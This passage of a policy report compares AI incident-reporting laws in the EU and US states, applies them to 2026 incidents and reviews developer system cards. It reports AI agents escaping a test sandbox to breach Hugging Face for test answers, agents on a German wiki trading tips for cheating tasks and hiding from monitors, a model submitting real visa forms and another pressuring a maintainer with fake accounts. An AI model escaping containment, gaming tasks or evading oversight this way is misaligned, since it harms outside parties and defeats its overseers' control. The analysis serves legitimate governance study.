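A separate duty already applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

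The Omnibus did not change this duty, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The Act's provision on fines for these providers began to apply a year later, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills this gap for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories promise an initial report within:

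- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The Code clarifies that harm to health in the Act's definition can be mental or physical. It also covers breaches that may not have hurt anyone yet. Signatories commit to looking for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to making it easy for users and other companies to report them.

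If several similar serious incidents happen within the reporting period, a signatory may cover them in one report. Each report should also include patterns from the signatory's monitoring that are connected to the incident, such as aggregate data on near misses. This is more than Article 73 requires, and it could give the AI Office a much better idea of how often a model fails. But a signatory sends these patterns only when it has a serious incident to report, so ten thousand conversations that each made a user slightly more dependent on a chatbot would not trigger a report.

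It is also unclear how the definition applies before a model is on sale. Article 3(49) refers to an AI system rather than a model. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

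California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

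The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

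The first three categories require actual harm. Deception counts without harm, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. The European Code of Practice would require a signatory to report it within five days.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion worth of damaged or lost property. The harm must arise "from a single incident", and the model must contribute to it materially by doing one of the following: (1) giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or committing an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or (3) evading the control of its developer or user.

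This threshold does not apply to critical safety incidents that involve stolen weights or a loss of control, where one injury is enough. The developer needs to report most other harm only if it passes the threshold. The overcharging payment system would have to take $50 each from more than 20 million customers to pass $1 billion, and even then it would probably not qualify, since a billing error is not theft and the system did not escape human control.

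The statute covers a few of the harms that a model helps a person cause. If a person used a model's expert-level advice to make a biological weapon and killed 60 people, the deaths would count, although a human released the weapon. If criminals cloned voices and stole $2 billion from pensioners, the loss would not count, because the statute does not cover fraud directed by humans and because the loss would come from thousands of separate calls instead of a single incident. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that is available in much the same form elsewhere.

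The 50-victim threshold is an odd choice for a reporting law, because a state government would learn of 50 deaths without a report from an AI company, although it may need one to learn that AI was involved. Officials are likely to learn something new from reports of less visible events, such as a single injury after a loss of control or a model that deceives its developer.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The summary can include only what companies have reported, so its total will leave out any harm below the threshold.

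### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's four kinds of incident and the same threshold for catastrophic risk, but gives developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same concept of a critical safety incident.

Under the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, developers would have had to report theft of a model, a critical failure of its controls or certain autonomous behaviour, even if nobody had been hurt, when the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm". In that respect the bill was wider than California's law. It set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the casualty figure was higher than California's. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the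 bill that December, she and the legislature had agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

The shared definition means that a harm missing from California's reports will usually be missing from the other two states' reports as well.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and environment | The same; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death, injury and property damage; deception of the developer |
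| Counting unit | One incident or malfunction, with no rule for adding them | The same; the Code allows one report for similar serious incidents | One incident; the catastrophic threshold excludes totals across incidents |
| Causal cut-off | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect | Harm from stolen weights, loss of control or a short list of model behaviours |
| Reporting threshold | One death or one case of serious harm; any relevant rights infringement | The same | One injury after weight theft or loss of control; otherwise over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over 1 billion dollars; no harm needed for deception |

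European law thus defines causation broadly but has no rule for adding events together. The state laws define causation narrowly, and their single-incident rule prevents developers and regulators from adding up separate events to reach the catastrophic threshold.

### Why legislators chose narrow thresholds

California's legislature first passed a broader bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including thefts and control failures that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would also have imposed much heavier duties, such as maintaining the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

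Newsom's central objection in his veto message was that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He warned that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it did not consider whether a system was involved in critical decisions or used sensitive data. The message is often read as a plea for lighter regulation, and Newsom did warn about curtailing innovation, but his objections do not justify reporting only disasters. If anything, they support the European method of starting from how a system is used.

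SB 53 kept the focus on the largest models and dropped most of the heavier duties. Its legislative findings call for alerting policymakers to risks from the most advanced systems while avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. They add that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Concern about burden is a good reason to exempt small companies but a weaker reason for a high harm threshold, since the few companies that can afford to train frontier models could also afford to report a theft that injured nobody.

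A better argument for a high threshold is that too many reports would burden whoever receives them. California sends its reports to an emergency office, which needs to hear quickly about a possible disaster and could easily miss one among thousands of complaints about bad advice. In the EU, reports go to product safety authorities, which routinely handle faults that injure one person at a time.

New York's main reason was consistency with California. Hochul presented the final RAISE Act as building on California's framework to create a common benchmark for the leading technology states. A developer can use largely the same process in both states but has less time to report in New York.

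Numerical thresholds also give companies more legal certainty. A company can count 50 deaths, but it may need a lawyer to decide whether harm to property is "serious". The European complaints that DLA Piper describes show the problems that broad wording causes. But the state laws are also imprecise in places. A developer that finds its model has acted deceptively must decide whether the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is at least as hard to judge as anything in Article 3(49).

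In Europe, legislators have narrowed the duty mainly by limiting which systems it covers. The European Union justified the delay in the Omnibus by citing late technical standards and national authorities, and the risk of significantly higher costs. The same law tightened the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk, because the old wording risked including too many systems in that class. Under the new definition, AI that serves only convenience or efficiency does not perform a safety function, but it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The change should therefore mostly remove systems that are unlikely to injure anyone, though these can still waste a little time or money for many people.

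## Did the legal thresholds catch the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach was an early test of the new reporting laws, and lawyers still disagree about whether any of those laws required a report.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

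The recorded harm was modest. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to the privacy association IAPP. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its monitor, reports that the agents stole no customer data.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists two harmed parties, OpenAI and Hugging Face, but the attached news reports describe others, including a customer of the technology firm Modal Labs and several third-party accounts and services. Someone who downloaded only the database's fields would miss these victims.

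### Applying the American definition

Only California's law was in force in July, though New York and Illinois share its definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena rule out every kind of incident that requires actual harm. That leaves deception of the developer, which has three required elements.

The statute requires that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means they had to solve the task. In July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their efforts. The AI Incident Database's later timeline includes an attempt to get past a bot check, but that was part of the attack on outside systems, and the statute counts only deception of the developer.

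The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this requirement. It began during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

The hardest element to satisfy is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that a breach with limited financial loss and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or huge damage that the statute is meant to address. A reasonable reply is that the statute's list of catastrophic behaviour includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and the agents had carried one out. The statute requires only increased risk, so the attack could qualify even though it did too little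 damage to be a catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. State officials were more definite, saying that the breach fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The definition is also somewhat circular. A developer may need a long investigation to establish whether its model deceived it or has become more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are supposed to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report is due.

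Older American laws don't fill the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the main ones: public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data, investors or consumers are affected.

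### The dispute over European law

OpenAI also notified the European Commission's AI Office. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that the EU's AI Act made this breach reportable but may not cover future ones.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the policy analyst Anselm Küsters thinks that even this breach probably fell outside the Act's reporting duty. The Act exempts pre-market research, testing and development, and the duty for general-purpose models applies to providers whose models are already on the market. OpenAI's test was internal and involved an unreleased model. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

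Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, raise a different doubt about whether the harm met the legal threshold. The breach killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably did no serious damage to rights or property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

Küsters's argument would be strongest for an incident involving only unreleased models. OpenAI has said it never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and the AI Incident Database lists it separately from the "pre-release" model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, the exemption may not cover the whole incident.

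Lawyers still disagree about the reporting duty, but the AI Office has started requesting information from model providers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after the office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic was included because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A regulator with the power to request information can get details even when the reporting duty is uncertain, but it first has to know that something happened.

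Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a European Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had sent no formal report about a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the EU AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

### The German wiki

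From late May to early July 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they made more than 15,000 edits to swap tips for cheating on the tasks OpenAI had set them and for hiding their behaviour from human monitors. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, a moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents responded by making backup copies.

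The agents' direct harm was to disrupt a little-used website and take up its moderator's time. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. But the agents were teaching each other to escape supervision, and those that later attacked Hugging Face coordinated in a similar way. Compared with the Hugging Face case, it is easier to argue that the wiki agents deceived their developer but harder to argue that they increased catastrophic risk, because they did so little damage.

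OpenAI confirmed the wiki case on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it. The company had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, and says it disclosed that breach the day after investigating. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, it classed the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that a model failed to follow human intentions. The choice of label therefore affected when the public heard about the case.

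No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode, according to Nolan. The company did file a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received it. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the episode does not clearly qualify as either.

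### The visa applications

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead, in May and again in August.

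The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems had not been compromised. The records show no harm apart from the nuisance. The risk was that a model told to practise could not be relied on to stay out of a live government process. A more complete application might have wasted officials' time or created a false record.

Anthropic itself told the government about the applications, though it probably had no legal duty to. Nobody was hurt, and the model seems to have substituted one form for another without deceiving its developer. The applications also caused none of the four outcomes in the EU's definition of a serious incident.

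### The UK institute's test

A July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, went wrong when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that no harm resulted. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the software, which would have been secondary harm.

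The state definition fits this case badly because the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer, and a government institute had set up the test. EU law probably did not require a report either, since none of the four outcomes it covers occurred.

| | Recorded direct harm | What else was at stake | Duty to report in the US | Duty to report in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Access to internal datasets and credentials | Larger attacks by unsupervised agents | No, according to California officials | Disputed; OpenAI notified the AI Office |
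| German wiki | Unwanted edits and a moderator's time | Agents learning to evade monitoring | No | Unclear; OpenAI filed a report |
| Visa applications | Nuisance from 20 incomplete forms | False records in a live government system | Probably not | Probably not |
| UK institute's test | None | Malicious code reaching the software's users | Probably not | Probably not |

### Early warnings and small harms

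These cases are strong evidence against reporting thresholds that require harm to have happened. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no escape by an AI system had clearly met the state definition. Even unsupervised agents inside another company's systems did not meet it. The facts are public and California's own officials read the threshold the same way, so this conclusion does not depend on guesses about unseen cases.

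Activity on the wiki stopped abruptly on 22 June, after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the site, and returned only briefly in July. The Nightingale collective, the researchers who uncovered the case, took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down. If so, a rule that covered control failures that cause no harm could have alerted a regulator weeks before the Hugging Face breach, though we can't know whether the regulator would have done anything useful with the warning.

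Without a clear duty to report, companies choose when to disclose an incident and to whom. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only when a newspaper asked.

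A lower threshold would not help if the developer failed to notice the incident. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September. A 15-day deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened that delay.

The same cases are weak evidence about aggregate harm. Each was a distinct event that someone could describe and date, and their combined damage was small. Rules that required a report of every escaped agent could still miss the hypothetical payment system's $20 million in overcharges, because no one would have lost control of the system.

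There are hints that small harms accumulated across websites. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages or shared data without permission. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for 53 occasions when OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside sites. The owner of one affected website might see only a little spam. Calculating the total clean-up work would require a list of all the sites, which outside researchers have been assembling piece by piece.

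Counting database entries would not give a reliable total, because an analyst could count the wiki takeover three times. The OECD monitor has two entries for that case, both with the wrong year. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has it starting in May 2023. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the Hugging Face breach.

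### How companies and governments responded

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). One expert suggested that such rules could also hold back competitors less able to afford them, which is a fair reason to suspect OpenAI's motives but does not improve the current threshold.

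In September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports with it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had already told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that legislators should expand the law to cover every developer.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. The vetoed bill covered control failures whether or not they involved deception, so it would have been easier to argue that the law required a report. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach increased the risk of critical harm.

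In October, after Anthropic's disclosures, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. But Fischer and Presta found in late November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such escapes, so the instruction seems to have had little legal force.

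Three federal agencies also published guidance (described in Hoefer) that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An event can qualify even if it affects no one outside the company, and near misses have a separate definition. The visa applications look much like a control incident, and the wiki case probably qualifies too. The guidance covers the kind of event that the state definition leaves out, but following it is voluntary.

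On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, even though, by its own officials' reading, OpenAI did not have to report the breach to the state. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the company's lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

No amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed by early December. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published on 10 November, still lists adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to secure.

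## What do developers' system cards measure, and what do they leave uncounted?

AI developers normally publish a system card before most people have used the model, so the card mainly describes how the model behaved in tests. Capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and policy tests measure how often its answers break the developer's rules, but neither counts people who have come to harm.

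### Which harms developers track

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that names the dangerous capabilities the company looks for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, but the company also published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53.

| | Main dangers tracked | Harm treated as severe |
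|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misaligned AI | "Catastrophic" harm |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | "Severe" harm, estimated for each scenario |

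OpenAI's figures come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. They are much higher than California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which Anthropic (2026) recommends as the model for other laws. If criminals used AI to steal $5 billion from pensioners, the loss would be far below OpenAI's figure. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes capability levels at which a model could pose "severe risk" without extra precautions.

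OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could lead to is plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind or scale, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition excludes most aggregate harm, which builds up slowly enough for a company to change the model before the total becomes severe. This is a sensible way to decide what to prepare for before a release, since the harm from a biological weapon can't be undone. But a company can correct a slow harm only if it keeps measuring it after the release.

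### How capability tests cover enabling harm

Weapons tests mostly measure whether a model could help someone cause harm, because a person would still have to build and use the weapon. Anthropic applies two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

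Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In its tests, specialists planned attacks with the help of a version that had no safeguards. They scored its "uplift", or how much it added to what they could do without it, from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

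In another exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had to protect crops from an invented fungus. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Comparing results with and without a model is the right way to measure how much it enables harm, but this comparison relied on the participants' own judgement.

The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, on which Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. Its reasons included the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

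It isn't always clear what result would cross a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November model also falls short of the higher threshold, but asks what number would have changed the decision. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the new model. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Yet no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. For its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind estimated how much harm each weapons scenario could cause, and called the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

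Cyber tests also cover harm that a model enables. Outside testers tried to get around Fable 5.1's safeguards by splitting attacks into harmless-looking requests. They produced a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw, in four of ten sessions, each time with the help of a weaker model. In three of those four, the weaker model assembled the exploit from generic, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had written. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well alone. If a criminal used this method, an incident record might name only the weaker model.

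OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. According to Future AGI, a company that sells AI testing tools, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release and a Critical one needs them during development. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first with critical cybersecurity capability. The grade describes what a model can do, so a model can be Critical without having harmed anyone. Thousands of people may also have committed small frauds with the help of a model that has no such grade.

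### Enabling harms with no capability test

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has no comparable test of how much the model could add to fraud, stalking or the production of sexual deepfakes. The company does test whether its models refuse some such requests. In one test, the model could operate a computer and refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse. A refusal rate indicates how easily a criminal could get help from the model, but not how many more victims the criminal could reach with that help.

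Newer models do not always refuse more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did worse than Claude Opus 5 in conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). By contrast, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles requests for help with fraud or with planning violent attacks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

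Evidence of actual misuse appears outside system cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. For its cyber cases, Anthropic tries to measure how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Scale would be an especially useful measure for fraud, where each theft may be small but the thief can repeat it thousands of times.

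These case studies cannot give a total, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel operations and says they are not typical misuse. They also include 37 pages on cyber operations but only four on scams and fraud, even though malicious use, including scams, was the most common failure Li and colleagues found in public databases.

Developers can reasonably test for weapons risks more thoroughly than for scams, because one successful biological attack could kill thousands of people, whereas a bank can sometimes refund a fraud victim. That difference justifies giving fraud a lower priority, but not leaving it out altogether. Under the frameworks, developers judge a capability by its worst plausible consequence, so they can leave out a common harm that is never catastrophic, however large its total becomes.

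### How often models break the rules

For its policy tests, Anthropic writes harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, then calculates the "harmless response rate", the share of answers that do not facilitate the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without extra instructions, about two percentage points below Claude Opus 5, and 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer website, where the model is given standing instructions.

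Most of the gap between the two models came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, even when they discourage drug use. Some public health workers might consider Fable 5.1's answer helpful, so the failure rate partly depends on what a company counts as a failure.

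Longer conversations can produce very different results. Anthropic has another Claude model play a user who gradually leads the conversation somewhere dangerous.

| Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm | Without extra instructions | On the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to single requests | 99.30% | 100% |
| Conversations handled appropriately throughout | 60% (± 14 points) | 94% (± 7 points) |

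The two rows use different grading rules, so the drop from 99.30% to 60% doesn't measure the effect of conversation length alone. Still, a reader who saw only the first row would get far too good an impression. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, though always in answers that also discouraged it. One such remark might do little damage, but a vulnerable person could read many of them over several months.

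Policy tests also measure degrees of harm poorly. Each answer to a single request passes or fails, so a slight lapse counts as much as dangerous instructions in the overall rate. An answer that breaks no rule passes, even if it makes the user a little more dependent on the model. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model had become less likely to present itself as a confidant in conversations about disordered eating, but the company did not report how often the model still did so.

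Some results in the same card bear on aggregate harm. Fable 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to repeat a falsehood at a business customer's request if the falsehood seems to do little harm. A company could use the model to tell one such falsehood to millions of customers. Anthropic also tests for political and demographic bias, where a slight lean in each answer could matter across a population. It found little bias, but no level of bias would trigger the precautions its framework prescribes for weapons.

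It is also uncertain how well test results predict ordinary use. cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that awareness of being tested seemed to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's automated behaviour audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The policy scores come from different tests, but the same problem could affect them too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

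### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion can do aggregate harm because shifting many people's opinions slightly could decide an election. The three developers treat persuasion differently.

OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. The removal fits OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since a society usually has time to notice a propaganda campaign and respond. But the rules and investigations address deliberate misuse, and a model could also shift opinions without anyone intending it.

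Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, leading to additional harm at a severe scale. The threshold can cover the combined effect of many conversations, but only if someone misuses the model and the resulting harm is severe. It probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that left millions of users slightly worse informed.

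Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers for manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's long-term beliefs without them realizing it.

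Anthropic put versions of its models with reduced safety training in a simulated set of social networks, with obstacles such as account bans, and told them to run campaigns lasting several weeks. One campaign aimed to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and the other to inflame divisions between social groups. Mythos 5.1 had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 on the first and 28.5 on the second, up from 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5.

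Those scores are in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish levels of ability, and its targets were simulations run by Claude rather than people. Both objections are sound. A simulated voter cannot show whether a real one would still hold a new belief a month later. But the public still doesn't know whether the model has a capability that Anthropic considers dangerous. The fully trained model refused to run either campaign.

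### From a rate to a number of people

Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions checked. The percentage alone doesn't show whether there were a handful of cases or tens of thousands. If Anthropic had checked a billion completions, there could still have been almost 100,000 cases.

The 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users that Gomez and colleagues cite comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it covers possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

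- 0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania;
- 0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

The two groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total either. The second group would include 1.2 million people over a year if it had the same members every week, and 62.4 million if its members were new each week. The true number is presumably in between, but it can't be narrowed down from weekly figures.

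OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. Suppose its method detected everyone with signs of psychosis or mania, but also wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users. About 0.05% of users would be false alarms, leaving roughly 0.02%, or 160,000 people, who really showed the signs. The method could also miss people who never mention their symptoms to a chatbot.

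The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness or suicidal thoughts. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis whether or not they used a chatbot, and some may have turned to it because they were already unwell. ChatGPT may have encouraged some of them to get help. To estimate the harm it caused, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use it, or follow users over time.

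Even an estimate of how many people received a bad answer needs another number:

people who received a bad answer = weekly users × share in a risky conversation × share of those who received a bad answer

OpenAI's figures supply the first two terms. System cards report something like the third, but they measure it on test conversations that developers deliberately made difficult. Fable 5.1 mishandled 40% of self-harm conversations without extra instructions, but that rate can't be applied to 1.2 million ChatGPT users because it comes from another company's model and ordinary conversations are probably easier to handle than the test ones. Developers could measure the third term by grading a random sample of real conversations.

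In response to these prevalence figures, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. A model's answers to such users are therefore more likely to appear in a system card. But psychological harm is still not a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework, so even a large rise in the number of affected users would not change a model's High or Critical grade.

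### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

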